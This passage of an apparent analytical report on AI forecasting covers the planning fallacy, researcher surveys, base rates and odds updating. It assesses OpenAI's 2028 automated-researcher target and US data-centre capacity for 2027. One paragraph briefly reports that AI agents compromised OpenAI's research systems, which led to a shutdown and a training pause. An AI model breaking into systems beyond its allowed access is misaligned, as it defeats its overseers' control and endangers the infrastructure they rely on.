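x^(−α)

Percival gives α as 0.92 for IT, so an overrun twice as large is only about 1.9 times as rare. When α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average, so one more very large overrun can always raise the average overrun of past projects.

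Typical projects go much better. Across 1,355 public-sector IT projects, the typical one kept to its budget but took 24% longer than planned. Delays at the largest AI data centres have mostly been similarly mild. Colossus 2, for example, took about a third longer to reach one gigawatt than xAI expected.

The planning fallacy can't be the only reason for those delays. Epoch AI builds no data centres, yet all five of its dates for gigawatt sites were too early. An outsider who bases forecasts on a developer's permits and announcements may adopt some of its optimism.

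It also explains dates for new abilities less well than dates for buildings, because a research breakthrough has no list of steps to underestimate. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes mainly labour and money, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has yet had. They thought people could predict grind fairly well, and gave the example of video games, which often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

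### Confusing a task with a job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. But the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. The Ledger also cites a projection that the supply will grow by another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will persist.

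Reading an image is only one part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare the result with the patient's history, discuss it with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for mistakes. Even if AI takes over much of the reading, hospitals may still need more radiologists. If the number of scans grows by a factor g and AI removes a share f of the work on each one, the number of radiologists needed changes by a factor of

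g(1 − f)

If AI removes a quarter of the work per scan while the number of scans increases by 40%, hospitals need 5% more radiologists. Faster and cheaper reading may itself lead doctors to order more scans.

Hinton's claim is more defensible if it covers only image reading. That task suits deep learning because hospitals hold millions of digital images and later tests often show the correct diagnosis. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial did not show that AI alone was better. The results also came several years after Hinton's first deadline.

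In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had the direction right but the timing wrong. That is fair to what he said about performance, but a hospital that had followed his advice about training would now be short of staff.

Amodei's prediction about code invites the same confusion, because writing code is only part of a programmer's job.

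### Confusing a test score with practical use

Test designers need tasks that a program can mark quickly, and developers can train models on similar tasks. Ordinary work often has unclear goals and no marking scheme. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, whose machine-learning problems are "clean", with good feedback and few tasks running in parallel. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code, so a high score on RE-Bench doesn't show that AI can automate that research.

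The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines expect, but more useful only at the slower rate that people with long timelines expect. Revenue is a counter-example, since it grew faster than either group predicted in the AI Digest survey. It is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because customers may pay for tools that disappoint them, but few would keep increasing their spending for long if they got nothing in return.

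A possible explanation is that usefulness rises suddenly once a model becomes reliable. If a job has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job without error only 36% of the time. It would score well on a test of single steps but fail at most whole jobs. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time, so a gain of four percentage points per step more than doubles the number of jobs it can do. Someone who has learned to discount test scores could easily miss that change.

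### Stale figures and expected slowdowns

When something grows exponentially, a forecaster who starts from an old figure will be too low even with the right growth rate. If a quantity doubles every d months and the starting figure is s months old, the forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(s/d)

With a doubling time of four months, a figure that is eight months old makes the forecast four times too low.

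The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem in spring 2026. On April 20 it began asking people how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year, and gave them a current value of 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for December and about 20 minutes below the experts' median.

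The AI Digest survey's revenue question had a similar flaw. The organisers also updated the reference score for SWE-bench Verified only several weeks after the survey opened, so some people based their forecasts on 55% when the best score was already about 72%. The median forecast was still too high, which shows that other errors can outweigh the effect of an outdated reference score.

Another mistake is to assume without a reason that growth will soon return to normal, as analysts did with the cloud companies' capital spending. A forecaster who expects a slowdown should be able to name its cause. In 2018, forecasters had a good reason to expect one in training compute, because at the existing growth rate the cost of the largest runs would have reached the world's whole hardware budget within a few years. The analysts had no comparable limit to point to for capital spending in 2024 or 2025.

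### Definitions chosen after the fact

A vague prediction gives its author several chances to be right. Suppose a prediction has four reasonable readings, each with a 20% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 59%. In practice, readings usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but a speaker who picks the definition afterwards still has better odds than one who fixed it beforehand. Amodei's prediction about code could be read in several ways, and OpenAI settled the exact meaning of "research intern" only after Altman had announced the target.

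Graders can also make a definition stricter. The AI Forecast Ledger judges Hinton by whether AI displaced radiologists, although the deadline he gave was for AI's performance. His advice to stop training radiologists makes the Ledger's reading reasonable, but other readings are possible.

Even a neutral grader has to make many such choices. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked AI researchers when each of 32 milestones would become feasible. Its full wording defined a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe that directly, so Levermore (2023) checked which milestones developers had publicly reached by February 2023. He counted 10, but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. When he changed his verdict on two milestones, the researchers'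 Brier score worsened from 0.19 to 0.21.

### Right direction, wrong year

The State of AI Report is well suited to studying timing errors because its forecasters set themselves a deadline of about a year. Just under half of its 69 graded forecasts were full hits. The forecasters have sorted 57 of the forecasts made from 2018 to 2024 by topic.

| Topic | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Score with half credit |
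|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7 | 1 | 2 | 75% |
| Policy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Biology | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Safety | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Media | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Research | 9 | 2 | 5 | 63% |
| Hardware | 3 | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| Investment | 1 | 1 | 2 | 38% |

The forecasters conclude that they predict technology and the people who build it better than they predict dealmakers and governments, but the evidence for this is weak. Their policy forecasts did slightly better than their research forecasts, and each of the two lowest scores is based on only four forecasts.

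They attribute their misses to "Timing, more than direction". In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

Even a forecaster with good judgement can be expected to miss like this. If an event has a 30% chance of happening each year, a forecast that it will happen within a year fails 70% of the time, but the event has an 83% chance of happening within five years. Many failed one-year forecasts will therefore come true later. This also makes being right about the direction a modest achievement, since a forecaster who waits long enough can claim to have been right about the direction of almost any growing technology.

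The forecasters also describe errors unrelated to timing. They predicted mergers of chip companies and a decline in investment in humanoid robots, but neither happened. They correctly predicted that AI would run on personal devices, but wrongly expected Apple to lead the way.

The forecasters' most recent results were unusually mixed, with two predictions right, five partly right and three wrong. One of the five partly right predictions was that opposition to data centres would spread across the US and sway some of the 2026 elections. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* explains that the opposition became a campaign issue, but the forecasters published their grade before the November vote.

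### Has human-level AI always been about 20 years away?

Armstrong and Sotala tested the old complaint that human-level AI is always predicted to be about 20 years away, using 95 predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single date, taking the midpoint if the speaker gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed were for a similar range of years ahead.

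The usual explanation for why people predict AI in about 20 years is that this is close enough to make the work seem important but too far away for anyone to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala called their evidence for this pattern weak. They found no support for a rival theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

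Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently mistaken a column recording how people reached their predictions for one recording who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

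Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the speaker's field.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away is strongest among people who chose to work on AGI or to write about the future. The groups are small, and Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse".

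People who make public predictions also tend to expect human-level AI sooner than their peers do. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* had 65 predictions left after removing duplicates and other doubtful entries, and surveys of similar people gave dates on the order of a decade later. The difference was largest in the early years, and the field's reputation for early overconfidence comes largely from those who spoke in public. All six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, whereas most respondents to a 1973 survey by the British researcher Donald Michie thought it would take at least 50, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes.

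### What AI researchers say in surveys

Surveys avoid some of this bias by asking everyone who published at certain conferences. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016, and 352 replied. They asked some respondents when AI would reach human level, defined as machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which sounds nearly the same.

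Each person gave three probabilities or dates. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and looked for the year in which the average reached 50%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a larger survey from autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and compared it with the earlier ones.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
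|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched. Their dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and 11 of them moved later. The respondents had apparently become more excited about AI in general without expecting particular abilities much sooner.

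The wording of the question affected forecasts more than the release of ChatGPT did. In 2023, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made the predicted date 69 years later. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suggested that respondents might think of occupations as including physical work, or that first considering particular jobs might change their expectations. People may also find it easier to imagine AI doing a list of tasks than replacing a whole occupation, such as surgery.

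The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The researchers asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put that date 17 years away. They asked the other half for the chance by certain years, and those answers put the 50% date 34 years away. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the published dates combine answers to both.

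Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the media and other writers had reported the survey result for tasks far more often than the much later one for occupations. When he combined both questions and used a different average, the date for a 50% chance became 2073. He had little confidence that his average was better and recommended giving a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

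Respondents' views of their own profession have held up especially poorly. The 2023 survey asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, and respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. Three years later, AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google and has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

### What the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026

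In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a median date for AGI of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters. It had put two questions to its panel in April and May:

- How likely is it that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists?
- If that happens, in which year will it happen?

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

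The dates are therefore predictions of when the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, assuming that happens this century. The median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of that at 80%. If the panel does agree this century, the experts put the chance that it does so before 2050 at 50%, and before 2065 at 75%. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 40% and 60%, so the unconditional median would be around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

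The panel's answer can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's November forecast of automated AI research in 2027, because AI could take over research at one company long before a cheap commercial product outperformed top lawyers, accountants and teachers. The survey also closed months before the year's largest mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the panel's view may well have changed by December.

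### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasts have mostly been too early for things that people must build, install or adopt, but they have been much too late for several purely technical results.

| Subject of the forecast | Usual error | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| AI taking over jobs or whole kinds of work | Too early | Assistants doing paid work by 2026, in Kokotajlo's 2021 story |
| Data-centre openings | Too early | The first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater |
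| Test scores | Too late | SWE-bench Verified |
| Research mathematics | Much too late | No clear case |
| Revenue and capital spending | Too low | Aschenbrenner's $100 billion |

Mathematics has produced the largest errors. In 2023, researchers gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. AI solved two of those, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, within about three years. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving any Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though another quarter gave it about 81%.

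Progress in mathematics may have been fast because a computer can check a proof, so an AI can make millions of attempts without waiting for people. By contrast, a data centre needs permits, and a hospital needs to trust a new system and know who is liable for its errors. Slow institutions do not explain the whole pattern, however, because revenue grew faster than expected even though it also depends on customers and managers.

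The pattern could also come from who makes the forecasts. Most of the dates that were too early, for products and buildings, came from companies with something to sell. Most of the dates that were too late, for mathematics, came from survey respondents who gained nothing by being bold. Separating the two explanations requires the same people to forecast both kinds of event. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions of several kinds that Metaculus forecasters had answered. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and in the number of AI papers, but across all the questions they had no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate.

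This suggests that the subject of a forecast affects its accuracy, whoever makes it. However, Prieto warned that some of the measures were poor guides to AI progress. For example, the computing questions included the speed of general-purpose supercomputers, and the largest misses came from a temporary rise in chip prices during the pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency mining.

The date on which forecasts are checked also distorts the evidence. In December 2026, a forecast that something would happen by 2025 can look right or too early, but not too late, because people count it as a success if the event came sooner than expected. A forecast for 2050 is still open unless the event has already happened, so the only error it can show by now is being too late. Executives tend to give near dates and survey respondents distant ones, so executives would look somewhat too early and respondents somewhat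 too late even if both groups were equally accurate.

The fairest test is to count the results of every forecast in a survey, including the unremarkable ones. Levermore did this for the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine would have happened by February 2023, and he judged that ten had. Multiplying or dividing every predicted waiting time by 1.5 would have made their Brier score worse. AI had progressed faster than expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in games and robotics. The researchers had given AI an even chance of beating the best human players of Angry Birds within four years and of folding laundry as well as a person within five and a half, and Levermore counted both as unmet. He finished a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the surprises in mathematics came later, so a new count would probably find more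 forecasts that were too late.

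## How should a reader assess a new projection from an industry figure?

Most projections reach readers through a headline or a short clip, without a definition or a probability. A reader can supply both in seven steps:

1. Find the original words in a transcript, post or filing.
2. Decide whether they are a target, a forecast, guidance, part of a scenario or a remark that something "could" happen.
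3. Write resolution criteria, with a deadline and a rule for awkward cases.
4. Choose a base rate from past claims of the same kind.
5. Look for evidence that is costly to fake, such as permits, power contracts, signed orders and outside evaluations.
6. Ask what the speaker gains from the claim, and what the speaker knows that outsiders don't.
7. State a probability and write down what would change it.

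The first three steps can make a claim much smaller. In February 2025 the developer Cloudburst announced a 1.2 GW data centre in San Marcos, Texas, of which 50 MW would open by the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that some public estimates later assumed that all 1.2 GW would open in 2026, which is 24 times what the company had promised. Cloudburst postponed the 50 MW phase to the fourth quarter, and by June it had not started on the building's shell.

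### Choosing a base rate

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, finds out how often they succeeded, and uses that rate as the first estimate, instead of starting from the details of the new case. Only evidence that sets the new case apart from the others should then change the estimate. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the method as a remedy for the planning fallacy, and Flyvbjerg later developed it for large construction projects.

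About 72% of American data centres scheduled to open within four quarters have opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A reader can therefore start by giving a developer's promise to open a site next summer about a 72% chance of being met, however good the plan sounds. The rate is lower for dates further away. Goldman expects about 60% of the capacity due in the next year to be on time, and about 50% over the next two years.

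Choosing the reference class is difficult. For a new OpenAI target, the closest class is OpenAI's earlier research targets, but only one has reached its deadline. A slightly larger class is the well-known AI claims that the AI Forecast Ledger has settled, which have an estimated hit rate of 29%, or 20% for executives' claims alone. The State of AI Report's 69 graded predictions are a much larger class, with a 48% success rate, but they come from analysts who look only a year ahead and have no product to sell. It is sensible to make the estimate twice, using a different class each time. If the projection looks unlikely with one class and likely with the other, the choice of class matters more than anything in the announcement.

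### Updating by odds

The next step is to adjust the base rate for evidence, which is easiest with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 30% is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Then

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose the base rate is 30% and the evidence is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 0.43 to 0.86, so the probability is 0.86 / 1.86, or about 46%. Many people would call this evidence strong, but the claim is still slightly less likely than not.

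A press release is weak evidence that a data centre will open on time, because data centres that open late had press releases too. The ratio is therefore close to 1, which hardly changes the odds. Evidence that costs money to produce better separates projects that open on time from those that open late. Texas began to require proof that a developer controls the site, and a study fee of at least $100,000, before a large project could seek a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests then slowed, and they think about 311 of the 410 GW in the Texas queue will never be real demand.

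Some evidence is much more informative when it is missing. Suppose that a year before opening, 95% of the projects that will open on time have their air permit, compared with 50% of those that will open late. If 60% of all projects open on time, having the permit raises the chance of an on-time opening to only 74%, but lacking it lowers the chance to 13%.

A reader can easily count the same evidence twice. Five articles about one announcement are a single piece of evidence, and so are three forecasts that rely on the same data.

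### OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028

In a written statement in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI had set internal goals of having an automated research intern, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He warned, "We may totally fail at this goal", so these are targets rather than predictions. The Information nevertheless called them a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

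OpenAI's account of what it will have in March 2028 has become less demanding:

- In October 2025 Pachocki described "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", as quoted by Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*.
- In June 2026 OpenAI expected that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of its research "in tandem with our own researchers".
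- In September 2026 OpenAI said it was making "strong progress" towards the March 2028 date, and described a researcher that "can work under human supervision".

A system could meet the later descriptions without meeting Pachocki's. The intern target changed similarly, since OpenAI did not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs when it declared the target met.

A reader who wants to hold the company to the original meaning could count the claim as met if, by March 31, 2028, an OpenAI system completes at least five of ten research projects without anyone correcting it along the way. Each project would take a skilled researcher three months, and the system starts from a one-page brief. Outside specialists choose the projects and judge the results without knowing whether a person or the AI produced them. If OpenAI misses the date because it deliberately slowed its research for safety reasons,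 the reader would still count the claim as missed but note the cause.

The three months are an assumption, because Pachocki said only "larger" projects, but they show how far an intern is from a researcher. OpenAI's intern handles some tasks that take a skilled person a few days. Going from three working days to sixty, or about three months, is a twentyfold increase, which takes about 4.3 doublings. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as recent reports suggest, AI would reach sixty days around the end of 2027. It would get there in late March 2028 on METR's trend since 2023, and in early 2029 on the trend since 2019. These dates are probably too early, because the trends come mostly from tasks that a program can check, and OpenAI's intern still needed help with much shorter work.

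A base rate of 25% is a fair compromise between the 20% and 29% estimated from the Ledger's claims. The table then adjusts this rate for three pieces of evidence in turn. The ratios are judgements, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.33 | 25% |
| METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before | 3 | 1.0 | 50% |
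| OpenAI said it reached the intern goal on time | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| OpenAI's descriptions of the goal became weaker | 0.8 | 1.2 | 55% |

METR's finding gets the highest ratio because it came from outsiders with internal data, although it concerned a rival. The final probability depends heavily on that ratio, rising from 38% with a ratio of 1.5 to 67% with a ratio of 5. The table omits the November forecasts of automated research in 2027 because they rest largely on the same finding.

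OpenAI's announcement isn't in the table either. The company set the targets on the day it completed its restructuring, which made it easier to raise money, as Harvey noted. It published the June version on the day it confidentially filed for an IPO, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026). A company in that position would want to publish an ambitious date whether or not it would meet that date, so the ratio is close to 1.

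The table also leaves out a deliberate slowdown, which OpenAI says is possible. On July 20 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems. For about two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models it meant to release. In August it further restricted its Astra model, and computing power for Astra-class work fell by 59% the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so restrictions on one model may delay the research less than they seem to. If there is a 15% chance that a slowdown pushes the project past the deadline, the probability of meeting it falls from 55% to about 46%.

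The chance that OpenAI will *say* it has met the target is higher, perhaps 75%, because it can choose the definition again.

The most useful indicator will be how often people have to intervene. Intervention was still common in 2026, even on tasks of less than a day. If OpenAI reports by mid-2027 that most week-long tasks succeed without intervention, the strict estimate should rise to around 70%. Planning also matters because it separates a researcher from an intern, and in August it was still a minimal part of the agents' output. If planning is still minimal by mid-2027, 30% would be more reasonable.

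Other signs are weaker. For example, fewer OpenAI researchers now ask colleagues for technical help, and one team has stopped holding office hours. That shows agents are good at troubleshooting, as a capable intern might also be.

### US data-centre capacity for 2027

Analysts, bankers and developers have all made versions of the second claim, about how much capacity will open in the United States in 2027, and their figures differ mainly in what they include.

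The American Public Power Association reported that, as of early 2026, the research firm Wood Mackenzie had counted 331 GW of disclosed American capacity for all years, with about 40% under active development. *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Synergy Research Group counted only 45 GW in the pipeline for the next few years. *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026) found that about 450 of the more than 3,000 projects on a list kept by the research firm Cleanview have no date, so those projects can't be counted as late.

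AllMind's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* lists 21.5 GW of capacity announced for 2027 and 6.3 GW under construction. These figures apparently come from Sightline Climate's spring count. TechSpot reports Sightline's 2027 total as more than 25 GW, with less than 10 GW under construction. TechSpot describes this capacity as American, but the total may be global, because TechSpot also describes the 16 GW due in 2026 as American and Latitude Media reported that figure as global.

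Goldman Sachs says that 36.3 GW of capacity is "scheduled" for 2027, but it seems to have already discounted this figure for delays. Its adjusted forecast for the last three quarters of 2026 is 11.5 GW, and 2.2 GW opened in the first quarter. The total of 13.7 GW is almost exactly the 13.6 GW that Goldman calls scheduled for that year. Its forecast of roughly 95 GW of total capacity by the end of 2027 also requires all 36.3 GW to open. If so, 36.3 GW is the forecast, and the original schedules add up to roughly 60 to 73 GW. A reader who applied Goldman's on-time rates of 50% to 60% to the 36.3 GW would discount it twice and get 18 to 22 GW, about half of Goldman's own forecast.

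The latest construction figures are from October, when Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) reported in *Datacenters 2027* that 60 GW was under construction worldwide and forecast that 50 GW would open in 2027. They also counted more than 24 GW due in 2027 at 40 large campuses, most of which were more than half built, with cooling and electrical equipment already outside. They say that companies have signed nearly $1 trillion of binding leases this year, which is evidence of demand because it commits those companies to spending the money. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells this data, but its customers would notice if the buildings were not built.

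To estimate the American share, one can use Arnold, in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, who put 15.9 of the 23.1 GW under construction worldwide in September 2025 in the United States. That is 69%. If the share is the same now, about 41 GW is under construction there. When building proceeds at a steady rate,

capacity opening per year ≈ capacity under construction / years to build

Goldman gives a typical building time of 18 to 24 months, which implies 21 to 28 GW a year. The table compares this with the other estimates, again assuming a 69% share for global figures.

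| Basis | US capacity opening in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Guess by the investor Brad Gerstner, about 25 GW worldwide | 17 GW |
| 41 GW under construction, two years to build | 21 GW |
| 41 GW under construction, 18 months to build | 28 GW |
| Forecast by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 50 GW worldwide | 35 GW |
| Forecast by Goldman Sachs, if already discounted | 36 GW |

A reasonable middle estimate is 27 GW, with an 80% range of 17 to 37 GW. This is below the two professional forecasts because both depend on sites being built faster than usual, and even Epoch AI's careful dates for the largest sites all turned out to be too early. It is well above what Sightline's spring count suggests because the half-built campuses alone probably include about 17 GW in the United States. The sources don't all measure power the same way, which could change any of these figures by a fifth or more.

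If the country added 27 GW, that would be more than three times the 8.5 GW it added in 2025, but more than half of the capacity once scheduled for 2027 might still not have opened.

The first useful check comes in April 2027. About 16% of the capacity that Goldman expected for 2026 opened in the first quarter of that year, and the same share of 27 GW is a little over 4 GW. The low end of the range becomes more likely if less than 3 GW opens between January and March 2027, and the high end becomes more likely if more than 6 GW opens.

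### How far to trust insiders

In both examples, the people with the most information also have something to sell. In *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*, Booth (2026) asked whether we should believe AI developers who expect a violent acceleration.

The case for deferring to industry figures is that they know things outsiders can't work out. They use models months before the public does, and they know which experiments failed and when the next large training run starts. Anyone who had watched Anthropic's unreleased model at work would have found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much less surprising than public forecasters did. The acceleration that METR found in Anthropic's internal data also surprised outside forecasters.

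One reason to doubt a projection from an industry figure is that most of the executives' best-known claims about 2025 were too early. Their inside information is mostly about the present and may not help much in predicting the future. Anthropic, for example, greatly underestimated its own revenue growth in 2026. Self-selection probably also makes people at these companies more optimistic than other experts.

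Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI's figures on how often its agents succeed leave out sessions with an unclear outcome. For example, if agents clearly succeeded in 60 sessions, clearly failed in 20, and had unclear outcomes in 40, the published success rate would be 75%. The true rate would be 50% if all the unclear sessions were failures. Readers can account for this exclusion because OpenAI explained it in its post, but they have no way to account for measurements that a company made and never mentioned.

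Much of this dispute is about how far ahead a forecast extends. If insiders see models six months before everyone else, they have already seen some of the progress that outsiders have to guess at. That head start covers more than a third of the roughly 16 months until March 2028, but only about 5% of the time until 2036. It makes sense to give insiders' forecasts considerable weight for next year's models and very little for the middle of the next decade.

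The weight a projection deserves also depends on who makes it and whether it serves them. Suppose a chief executive would announce a near date 90% of the time if it were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong. The announcement would then raise a reader's estimate that the date is right from 30% to only about 36%. If an employee answering anonymously would name that date 60% of the time if it were right and 30% if it were wrong, the same estimate would rise to 46%. Admissions also deserve more weight than boasts. OpenAI's September post, which Fortune called "unusually granular", reported how often people had to step in. The company could have left that figure out, and it is more believable than a claim of "strong progress" because it makes the agents look worse.

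### Outside sources of information

Readers who don't want to rely on the companies have four main alternatives, each with its own blind spots.

| Source | Information it draws on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting platforms | Public evidence, weighed by people with known records | Unreleased models, and questions that nobody can define |
| Prediction markets | Public evidence, and whatever private knowledge traders bet on | Reliable odds when few people trade or the payout is years away |
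| Independent evaluators | Internal data where a company allows it, or physical evidence | Whatever the company withholds, and companies that refuse |
| Required disclosure | Comparable figures from every company | Anything the rules don't name or nobody measures |

Forecasting platforms are the best place to find out what a well-informed outsider should think. Their main advantage over an executive is that they check past forecasts against what happened. But thousands of forecasters who read the same blog posts will all lack the same inside information, so their agreement is weak evidence of what is happening inside a company.

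On a prediction market, an employee who knows that a model is late could profit by betting on it, and the price would reflect some of that knowledge, but many employers would forbid such a bet. Prices for distant events are also hard to interpret. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the market pays no interest, a contract that they think has a 55% chance of paying $1 in ten years is worth only about 34 cents today, so a reader who took the price as a probability would get 34% instead of 55%.

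Independent evaluators can check a company's account directly, but often under conditions the company sets. METR needed Anthropic's permission and could not publish most of its best evidence. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permit records, which don't require a company's permission and now cover 86 data-centre sites. These are strong evidence of whether a building has cooling equipment, but they provide almost no information about what the chips inside are doing.

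AI companies disclose so little voluntarily that Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, called one October report on self-improving AI "a rare look" at their efforts. OpenAI itself says AI companies should be required to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Such a rule would make it harder for companies to publish only when their results are good. It would work best with common definitions, because readers could not compare companies that each defined "intervention" differently. Companies might also start to work towards whatever figure they had to report.

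Data centres show why voluntary disclosure is not enough. The developer QTS lists the status of each project on its website, so Sightline's analysts could see that about a quarter of its nearly 5 GW pipeline was due to open by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that date. Latitude Media reported in early 2026 that Amazon, Meta and the Stargate partners were not sharing their timelines. A reader who compared only the published records would conclude that only QTS was running late.
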